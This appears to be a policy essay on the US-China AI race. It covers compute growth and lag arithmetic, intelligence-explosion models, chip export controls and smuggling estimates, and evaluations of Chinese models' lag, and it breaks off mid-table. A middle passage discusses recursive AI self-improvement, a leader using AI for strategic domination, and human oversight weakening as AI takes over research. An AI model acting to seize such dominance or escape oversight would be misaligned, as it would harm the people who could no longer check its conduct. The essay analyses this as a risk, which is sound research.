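Slower growth has a cumulative effect. Suppose two sides start with equal effective compute, and the leader's then grows 15-fold a year while the follower's grows fivefold. Suppose also that both sides' models initially get half the answers wrong on a test, and that each fivefold increase in effective compute halves a model's errors.

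| Years | Compute ratio | Time lag (months) | Leader's score | Follower's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 84.4 | 75.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 16 | 95.1 | 87.5 |
| 3 | 27 | 25 | 98.5 | 93.8 |
| 6 | 729 | 49 | 99.95 | 99.2 |

The follower falls eight months further behind every year, so it is about 16 months behind after two years and four years behind after six. But the gap in scores peaks at about nine points after the first year and shrinks to less than one point after six. Someone who saw only the scores could then conclude that the follower had caught up, even though it still makes about 17 times as many mistakes as the leader. Whether that difference matters depends on whether the user is more like the first engineer or the second.

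The test in this example favors the follower because it assumes that five times as much compute halves a model's errors. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving errors by training alone takes roughly 90 times as much. At that rate, the scores would take about 17 years to converge instead of six. Convergence would come too late to help a country that fears losing a war in 2030.

Published estimates often measure the lag backwards, as the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. In the example above, that lag after two years is about ten months rather than 16, because the leader covered the distance at its own faster pace. The two figures agree only when both sides grow equally fast. 80,000 Hours uses the backward measure when it estimates that the best Chinese models match American models from six and a half months earlier. If China's effective compute is growing more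 slowly than America's, Chinese laboratories would need longer than that to reach today's American level on their own.

A lasting difference in growth rates also helps the leader more than a one-off advantage in chips. If both sides grow at the same rate, an elevenfold advantage will put the leader the same number of months ahead in five years as it does now. Export controls would lengthen the lag only if they kept China's effective compute growing more slowly than the leader's year after year, or if the whole field slowed down.

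### Whether a lead compounds

So far the growth rates have come from outside the model. In Amodei's "runaway advantage", AI itself raises them by doing research.

The simplest mathematics of this idea has one equation, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes as his starting point. If *A* is the capability of AI, it grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ

When *r* is 1, growth is exponential. When *r* is below 1, each gain helps less than the one before, and growth is slower than exponential. When *r* is above 1, each gain speeds up the next, and the curve rises towards infinity as it approaches a fixed date. Such a curve could describe part of what happens, though nobody expects capability to become infinite.

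If a follower is on exactly the same curve as the leader but six months later, it stays six months behind whatever the value of *r*. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays constant if *r* is 1, shrinks towards one if *r* is below 1, and grows very large if *r* is above 1. Ord likewise warns that self-improvement would widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

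A lead can therefore compound while staying the same number of months, because each month comes to contain much more progress. The lead grows in months only if the follower is on a slower curve, for instance because it has fewer chips to run AI researchers on.

#### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, try to measure whether AI has reached the explosive case. They look for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress would speed up even if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same. Research effort produces better algorithms, which produce more capable models, which in turn add to research effort. This loop sustains itself if the strengths of its three links multiply to more than 1.

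They put the first link at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the second, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Each 2.7-fold gain in effective compute has added about 6.5 points. For the process to keep going, the third link must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent more research productivity for each point on the index. At that rate, a 2.7-fold gain in algorithms would also raise research effort 2.7-fold.

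The estimate for the third link is a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point, which compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since said in a survey that Claude makes them four times as productive. On these figures, a 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms multiplies research effort by about 1.8, and the acceleration fades unless people add more researchers or chips.

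Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. However, 9 percent is an average since early 2025, and they expect the latest models to add more per point than earlier ones. The first link is uncertain too. They use an older estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, but they also cite a newer estimate of tenfold. Using tenfold in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold from 15 to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. But the threshold rises if research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year. This is quite possible, since OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used for running AI coders grew 100-fold in six months.

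The best current estimate is therefore that AI speeds up AI research, but that this acceleration does not yet sustain itself. This is evidence against a runaway lead today, but it doesn't rule one out next year.

#### What could strengthen or break the loop

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, agree that the gains have not reached the threshold but believe newer systems are getting close. They report that, by Anthropic's own measure, AI completed 26 percent of the company's research work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. The paper's 22 contributors include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's best-known scientists.

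Chan and colleagues focus mainly on what happens once AI does all the research. Progress then accelerates if AI researchers improve their successors faster than new discoveries become harder to make. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that suggest this condition holds in three areas of AI research. If nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. They stress that these estimates rest on little data and simplified models.

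A shortage of compute for experiments is one of several possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask whether extra researchers, human or AI, can make up for it. If researchers are a poor substitute for compute, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for compute. The limited evidence suggests that better software alone could produce an explosion if small experiments reveal enough about large models, but not if experiments have to grow in step with the largest models.

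This disagreement affects how much a lead in chips would help a country seeking dominance. If experiments need a great deal of compute, there is no runaway, but the country with more chips can run more experiments and keep improving faster. If experiments need little compute, progress may accelerate sharply, and the number of chips matters less for making discoveries. Chips would still matter, because AI researchers run on them. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's present compute could support the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. A rival with a ninth of the chips could run a ninth as many AI researchers.

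Uneven progress could also stop the loop. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system whose total cost is the sum of two parts, and AI can reduce only one of them. If each part accounts for half the cost, even eliminating the part AI can reduce only doubles efficiency. Progress speeds up for a while, then depends on the other part again.

AI may also get much better at a narrow set of tasks, such as writing efficient code, without improving as much at the tasks that matter for the wider economy. A leader could then be far ahead in AI research but only slightly ahead in biology, logistics or diplomacy.

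Ord calls the length of each round the "generation time" and proves that capability cannot approach infinity by a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential. If d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, for example, the proportional growth rate keeps rising but capability is finite at every date. The main training run of a large model can now take three months or more, so a six-month lead would cover about two rounds. Developers can shorten the rounds by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, but nobody knows by how much.

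The analysis so far treats each developer as a separate self-improvement loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several research organisations together and finds that, if they share their improvements, the field can accelerate itself even when no single organisation can. Everyone who takes part in the sharing would then benefit from the acceleration. A country that sealed off its laboratories to protect its lead might slow its rivals, but its own progress might also no longer sustain itself. Amodei's runaway advantage requires a leader that can sustain its own acceleration without outside help.

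### When a few months could be decisive

A decisive strategic advantage requires much more than the best model. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind the view that a country should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI must be feasible soon, a rival must be racing towards it or likely to start, and the country's security must depend on who wins. A country that controls AGI while its competitors do not have it must also be able to take control of them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this last assumption. The country would also have to finish taking control before its competitors built AGI themselves.

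On the most explosive estimates of AI progress, a lead of a few months could be very large. If progress were ten times as fast as today, a six-month lead would equal about five years of progress at today's pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a software feedback loop could increase effective compute a millionfold within a decade. If the leader got all of that increase before the follower got any, a follower whose effective compute grew tenfold a year would need six years to match that gain. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that small differences in developers' technical skill could lead to large differences in power.

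The follower would probably get some of the acceleration too. If it has enough chips and researchers to start its own acceleration six months later, it goes through the same five years of progress six months after the leader did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also argues that the loop must level off eventually, though perhaps far above the efficiency of the human brain. Once the leader reaches that plateau, the gap in capability closes. The leader would therefore be far ahead for months, and whether its superiority became permanent would depend on what it did to the follower in that time. The follower could shorten this period by stealing or copying the leader's model.

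Turning better models into power over another state also takes time. Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. An attack on computer networks needs no new factories, and AI could plan and carry it out at its own speed. AI can also speed up defence, but a follower would have to defend itself with weaker AI or fewer copies of it. Most other kinds of power depend on physical work, and Chan and colleagues point out that even superhuman AI would have to wait for experiments and new supply chains, and that better hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture. A country that made five years of software progress in six months would not also get five years' production of missiles, ships or chips in that time.

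A lead of a few months is more likely to be decisive if the acceleration covers many fields, if the follower can't copy it or start its own, and if the leader can disable the follower mainly by digital means. All three conditions are possible, but current evidence doesn't establish any of them.

The leader would also have to spend the months of its lead on domination rather than caution. Chan and colleagues expect human oversight to weaken as AI takes over the research, because people would lose the opportunity and the expertise to find faults. If the leader paused to check whether its systems still followed instructions, the follower would have time to start its own acceleration, but without a pause the leader's attack would rely on systems it had not had time to test.

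## Counting chips: the compute gap and the effect of export controls

The formal models take the compute ratio as given. The real ratio between America and China is hard to determine because smugglers hide their sales and American cloud companies do not disclose how much capacity they rent to Chinese customers.

### How analysts estimate a country's compute

Analysts count each type of chip a country can use and multiply the number by that chip's performance. The sum has five parts:

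usable compute = domestic chips + legal imports + smuggled chips + chips rented abroad − failed chips

The usual unit of computing power is the H100-equivalent (H100e). A chip's value in H100e is its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of the H100, an Nvidia processor that first shipped in 2022. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, counts as about 0.15 H100e.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* works through this sum with chips acquired up to about the end of 2025.

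| Source of China's compute | Median (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is somewhat too high because it omits the last step, subtracting chips that have burned out. A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from the compute China's models need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude, and a single news story can change the inputs. After American prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, ChinaTalk raised its estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

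Counting in H100 equivalents (H100e) also distorts the comparison. It can understate the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but moves data in and out of memory quickly, and so may run finished models better than an H100. It can also overstate Chinese chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C is worth about 0.77 H100e by its specifications, but DeepSeek's researchers found it performs only 60 percent as well as an H100.

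### From China's total to a ratio

ChinaTalk compares its estimate of China's compute with a world total of about 20 million H100e. By that comparison, the rest of the world would have about six times as much compute as China, or three to ten times as much across ChinaTalk's range. America can use most but not all of the compute outside China.

Other estimates differ partly because they count different things. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts AI chips regardless of quality and projects 14.3 million in the United States and 4.6 million in China by the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a five-to-one American advantage for 2024, the same ratio Segal gives for May 2025. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the American advantage at roughly ten to one. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* leaves out rented chips and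 projects that in 2026 China will own less than 5 percent as much compute as the United States. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, considers only chips made in 2026 and assumes no exports or smuggling.

| Estimate | What it compares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of chips, end of 2025 | 3 to 1 |
| AI Futures Project | Advanced AI chips, 2024 | 5 to 1 |
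| ChinaTalk | Rest of the world against all compute China can use | 6 to 1 |
| RAND | Compute capacity, 2025 | 10 to 1 |
| *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* | Compute owned, 2026 | Over 20 to 1 |
| IFP | New compute made in 2026, no exports or smuggling | 21–49 to 1 |

The highest ratio describes new production, while most of the others describe chips already in use. New production matters more each year because output is growing quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million H100e in 2026, more than the whole stock in ChinaTalk's comparison. If China added 1.5 million in the same year, the ratio of six to one would rise to about nine to one.

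### The figures Anthropic repeats

Anthropic writes that Huawei will produce compute equal to 4 percent of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These figures come from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. He took the performance of each company's future chips from its published plans and multiplied it by the number of chips he assumed the company would make. He assumed that Nvidia would make 4.5 million chips in 2025 and that its output would grow 50 percent a year.

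The 4 and 2 percent figures come from McGuire's high case for Huawei, though Anthropic does not say so. In that case Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, twice as many each year as in his median case. The median case gives under 3 percent, falling to 1 percent by 2027. Anthropic therefore slightly weakened its own argument by repeating the figures that make Huawei look strongest. McGuire's analysis is also slightly inconsistent, since one passage gives 5 percent rather than 4 for the high case in 2026.

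Epoch AI reaches a similar result with a different method, estimating how much memory Huawei can obtain and how many chips that memory allows. It forecasts 1.5 million Huawei chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. The average Nvidia chip is also nearly seven times as powerful, so Nvidia would produce about 25 times as much compute. Huawei's share would be just under 4 percent, and at most 6 percent within Epoch's margin of error. Both analyses have the weakness of relying on plans that either company could miss or beat.

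Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's doesn't give the ratio of Chinese to American compute, because China has other chip designers and a large stock of foreign chips, and America also has chips from Google and Amazon. Comparing arithmetic speed may also understate how well Huawei's chips run models, which often depends on how fast a chip can read its memory. Epoch assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, and finds that the two chips may offer equal memory speed per dollar.

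Anthropic's other figure, an American advantage of about 11 to 1 under tighter controls, is harder to assess because its paper attributes it to "one study" without giving the study's name or assumptions. ChinaTalk's numbers make it plausible. Without rented chips, China would have 1.8 million H100e and the rest of the world about ten times as much. If the smuggled chips had never arrived either, the ratio would be nearly 14 to 1. But these ratios compare China with the rest of the world, not just the United States, and new rules would not remove chips already in China.

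### What limits China's production

#### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuits on silicon with light. The most advanced machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength lets them print the finest details. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese versions until after 2030. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre with its best process in mass production. TSMC fits about 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, and Epoch expects TSMC to keep a twofold advantage through 2030.

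#### Older lithography and its servicing

SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and prints fine patterns in several passes. This is slower and more expensive, and each extra pass can introduce errors. SMIC still has considerable capacity. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month by the end of 2025 and would reach 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of this capacity for Huawei's AI chips, it could make tens of millions of processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) a year.

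Older lithography machines therefore limit the quality of China's chips more than the number. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to restrict servicing of these machines as well as sales. A ban on sales affects only future capacity, but a ban on servicing would also reduce existing factories' output as their machines wear out.

#### High-bandwidth memory

Memory is currently the tightest limit on China's production of AI chips. These chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect around the start of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips that year, of which only 240,000 will use Chinese HBM. Half of the 1.5 million will use a slower kind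 of memory, and the rest will use stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, it would produce about 1/200 as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 1/100 as much in 2028. The gap would only about halve, even though Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM would fall from 73-fold to 11-fold, because the compute Nvidia gets from each gigabyte would rise from about three times Huawei's to nine times. By 2028, Huawei's weaker processors would therefore matter almost as much as its shortage of memory.

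*Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, is more optimistic about China and puts its HBM only one generation behind, while Epoch puts it two behind. But even a company that can make the right generation of memory may be unable to make enough of it.

#### Production yield

Yield is the share of chips that work. If defects are spread at random with density *D*, the yield for dies of area *A* is about e^(−*DA*), so it falls exponentially as dies get larger. Epoch gives the example of a factory where 70 percent of dies the size of a phone chip (137 square millimetres) work. At the same defect density, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would.

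This probably explains why Huawei moved from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to two of about 400 in the 950. At Epoch's illustrative defect rate, the change would raise the yield from about 18 to 35 percent. But smaller dies also have less processing power, and by McGuire's measure the 950 has less than the 910C.

Huawei hopes to get around the density limit by stacking processor dies, but doesn't plan to do this in its AI chips until 2030. Epoch also tested some extreme cases. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, it would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's output. A very optimistic expansion of Chinese memory production would bring Huawei's output in 2030 to between 12 and 18 percent of Nvidia's 2028 level.

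### What limits the American side

Chips add to a country's compute only once they have electricity. *Global Compute and National Security* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) warns that permits and energy shortages hold back American data centres. McGuire lists electricity generation among the areas where China equals or surpasses the United States. The American advantage in compute could therefore be smaller than production figures suggest if chips lack power.

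More efficient chips would help, and Nvidia claims that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. Companies can also build abroad. An agreement with the United Arab Emirates includes plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. This eases the shortage but puts part of a supposedly democratic lead in a monarchy. CNAS wants safeguards to prevent the Gulf states from overtaking the United States in compute.

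Reliance on Taiwan is a more serious weakness. The American advantage in new chips depends on TSMC's factories continuing to run. A war or blockade could stop most of Nvidia's production, while SMIC might continue to supply Huawei. America would keep its larger stock of existing chips, but those chips would lose value as they aged. According to IFP, recent generations of chips have been useful for training frontier models for about four years.

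McGuire reports that Taiwan's TSMC also illicitly made nearly three million AI chip dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Some of what looks like Chinese production in those years was therefore Taiwanese.

### What the controls have changed

Measuring the effect of export controls requires an estimate of how much compute China would have had without them. No comparable country developed AI over the same years without controls, so any estimate depends on assumptions.

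Nvidia's past sales give a rough idea of how much compute China could buy without export controls. McGuire says that China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, while Reuters' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) says it once provided 13 percent. If China could still buy 13 to 25 percent of Nvidia's output, it would get about 3 to 6 million H100e in 2026. That single year's supply would exceed ChinaTalk's median estimate of all the compute China can use.

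This calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because Chinese companies might not have kept up with the boom in American spending even without the controls. American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend less mainly because they cannot get chips. But Anthropic says Chinese laboratories also lack the revenue and capital to compete. To the extent that this is true, the controls account for less of the gap.

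The controls also took effect gradually. After the first rules in October 2022, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as the chips they replaced. Washington restricted them a year later, and Nvidia then sold about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. The HBM stockpile delayed the effect of the memory controls by more than a year. China's strong models of 2024 and 2025 are therefore better evidence of what its laboratories could do under controls with large gaps than under strict ones.

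Chinese developers report a shortage of compute. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, including in a technical paper in December 2025. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Companies that want more chips have a reason to emphasise shortages, and officials who want the controls lifted have a reason to call them useless. DeepSeek's behaviour is stronger evidence than these statements. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, failed to complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

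### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents of compute into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of the compute inside China at the median estimate and more than half at the top of the range.

Epoch estimated the same quantity in two ways. One method adds up alleged diversions from legitimate suppliers, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each sells. The median estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively. Much depends on how many cases go undetected. Epoch assumes that about a quarter are detected, partly because that is roughly the rate for tax evasion, but nobody knows whether the rate for chip smuggling is similar.

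Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged diversions. In one, Supermicro employees allegedly diverted chips equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but inspectors found only about 86,000 of them. By contrast, C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth only $13.4 million in total. Watching a few large buyers could therefore stop more smuggling than catching many small traders, unless the small traders are better at avoiding detection.

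ChinaTalk's median estimate is that chips rented abroad provide more than a third of China's compute. Renting them was legal until November 2026. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a German article for investors, cites lower figures from IFP, which put total Chinese compute at 1.7 million H100e by the end of 2026, about 23 percent of it abroad. Three-quarters of the rented chips were in Southeast Asia.

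ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use distant data centres for large training runs, because of delays in sending data. But Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asia. If that is right, rented chips help Chinese laboratories compete at the frontier as well as serve customers.

The new American rule on remote access applies above roughly 750 H100s. It also covers chips already abroad, and Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that their owners have 90 days to get a licence or drop Chinese customers. Recommendation systems for shopping and similar commercial uses are exempt.

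IFP had expected rented chips to provide about half of the 1.3 million H100e that China would add in 2027. If enforcement worked perfectly and nothing replaced the rented chips, the rule would roughly halve that year's growth. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* also reports that several Chinese laboratories now wait a year or more between releases instead of six months. But Mint warns that owners in Malaysia may rush to smuggle their chips into China, which would turn some rented compute into smuggled compute.

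### The changing policy on H20 and H200 chips

In April 2025 Washington required a licence to export the H20 to China. It lifted the restriction in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports. McGuire called this almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. However, Beijing also held back imports of the better chip when Washington later offered it, which counts against his view.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has almost six times the H20's processing power. Rules issued in January capped shipments at half the volume sold to American customers and required tests in the United States. By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Reuters reported that none had arrived. After a summit in Beijing, Trump said that China "chose not to" approve the purchases because it wanted to develop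 its own chips (Tom's Hardware, *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*).

Nvidia did later sell China $2.4 billion of licensed H200s and related products in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Another 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The H200 uses the same processor die as the H100, so these chips alone would add about a fifth to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that 280,000 H200s would have given DeepSeek as much compute as Colossus 2, one of the largest American data centres, as of March 2026.

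On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. When Nvidia accepted export limits on 30 November, it did not signal a return to open sales. The company also said it would require cloud companies outside the United States to use software that checks where their chips are, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación* (2026).

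In 2026, Beijing kept out hundreds of thousands of chips that Washington was willing to let China buy. China's shortage that year was therefore partly its own government's choice, which makes the effect of American controls even harder to isolate. That choice could also be temporary. IFP estimated that unlimited H200 sales would reduce America's advantage over China in new compute from at least 21:1 to between 6.7:1 and 1.2:1.

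### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Critics of export controls argue that they force China to build the chip industry they are supposed to hold back. Some American officials seem to have agreed. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, one reason for approving H200 sales was that they might slow China's push for self-sufficiency in chips. Beijing shares the premise, since it fears that imports would weaken its own chipmakers.

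Chinese suppliers have gained customers. Nvidia had about 95 percent of China's advanced chip market before the controls tightened. By 2025 its share had fallen to 55 percent and Chinese companies had 41 percent, according to IDC figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic chips will take nearly 90 percent of the high-end market in 2026. Huawei forecasts AI chip revenue of about $12 billion that year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025.

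These shares can mislead because they would rise if imports stopped, even if Chinese factories produced no more chips. Huawei can dominate its home market while producing 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. Bernstein, an investment research firm, expects Chinese capacity to exceed domestic demand by 2028, according to Forkast, but McGuire expects China's shortage to get worse because demand is growing faster than production. Both could be partly right if Beijing's restrictions and the weakness of domestic chips lead companies to buy fewer chips than they otherwise would.

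Anthropic replies that China's chip programme predates the controls. Beijing had launched the Made in China 2025 industrial plan and a national chip investment fund years earlier. CNAS puts investment through the fund at close to $100 billion. IFP adds that Beijing will create demand for domestic chips whatever Washington does. The plan and the fund show that China wanted self-sufficiency before 2022, but they don't show that the controls made no difference to how fast it pursued that goal. Nvidia's 95 percent share suggests that the state had not yet persuaded Chinese companies to buy Chinese AI chips.

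Some export controls may also speed up China's self-sufficiency while others slow it down. Restrictions on finished chips give Huawei customers, revenue and feedback from developers, which could improve its immature software. Restrictions on lithography machines and HBM reduce what it can make for those customers. IFP's view that imported chips add to China's supply instead of replacing domestic ones is convincing while memory limits production, but less so as Chinese HBM output grows and Huawei needs buyers for more chips.

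Several kinds of data would help settle the dispute:

- Monthly orders for Huawei's chips from private companies would show whether demand jumped after each tightening and fell when the H20 was available.
- Spending by SMIC and the memory maker CXMT, compared with their plans from before October 2022, would show how much they accelerated. Similar figures for Chinese chipmaking that no American rule restricted would provide a rough control group.
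- Yields and HBM output would show whether the extra money produced more working chips.

Much of this information is secret. American Affairs notes that Beijing has also put TechInsights, a company that examines chips, on its list of unreliable entities for reporting that TSMC had made chips designed by Huawei.

Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. The launch may be an early test of whether pressure speeds up Chinese production. If the chip arrives in large numbers with Chinese memory, the critics will have better evidence that it does. A small batch that depends on smuggled HBM would suggest that Huawei has only brought the launch forward.

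## Testing models: how far behind the followers are

Published estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones range from almost nothing to about eight months. The estimates differ mainly because evaluators test the models on different tasks and convert the results into different measures.

### What users prefer

Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed". Its main evidence comes from the Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A model's rating rises when it wins and falls when it loses, as in chess. In March 2026 the top-rated American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top-rated Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford HAI puts the difference at 2.7 percent.

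The percentage means little, because only the differences between ratings affect the predicted results. If the Arena took 1,000 points off every model, its predictions would stay the same, but the American lead would become 8.4 percent. The 39-point gap is more useful, because the usual chess formula converts it into a prediction that voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100.

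Two models can split the vote almost evenly even when one is more capable, because someone who asks for a polite email may be happy with either answer, and few voters can check a difficult proof. The gaps between American companies are also small. In March, Anthropic was 22 points ahead of OpenAI, which was 17 points ahead of the best Chinese model. Stanford HAI itself cites research suggesting that companies can raise their ratings by training on Arena-style data, without making their models more capable in general.

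### What government evaluators find

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a very different result. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in mathematics, science, abstract reasoning, software engineering and computer security, and concluded in May that the model was about eight months behind the best publicly available American models.

CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. Each model *i* has an ability *θᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them:

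*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then scales ability so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times better. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time, but on one that DeepSeek's model solves 90 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 would only improve that to about 99 percent. CAISI converts the gap to months by finding when the best American model was at DeepSeek's level. The closest match was GPT-5, then about eight months old.

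CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, so it isn't a disinterested judge. But it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, and it ran DeepSeek's model on machines it had rented itself.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has looked at one field, computer security. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai, four to seven months behind closed American models. AISI used two kinds of test:

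- In 70 short tasks, models had to find flaws, break ciphers or take programs apart. The easiest needed some technical background and the hardest needed an expert with more than ten years' experience.
- In a simulated company network, models had to carry out a 32-step attack without help. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on the short tasks and one nearly seven months old on the longer network attack test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network test it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best American model at such attacks at the time. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag is therefore too low for DeepSeek on the network test.

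Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed closer to the best American models at its launch than in a later test of its cyber capabilities. When the model came out on 16 July 2026, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it might rival the best American systems, and that China appeared to be "rapidly erasing America's lead". A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven.

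The institutes also asked Kimi K3 to turn 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code into attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws. These early results come from a small set of tests, but the difference is too large to put down to chance.

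### One model, several lags

GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, and several evaluators tested it within weeks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability on par with that of an American model from December 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a much shorter lag using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from a range of tests.

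| Measurement of GLM-5.2 | American model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
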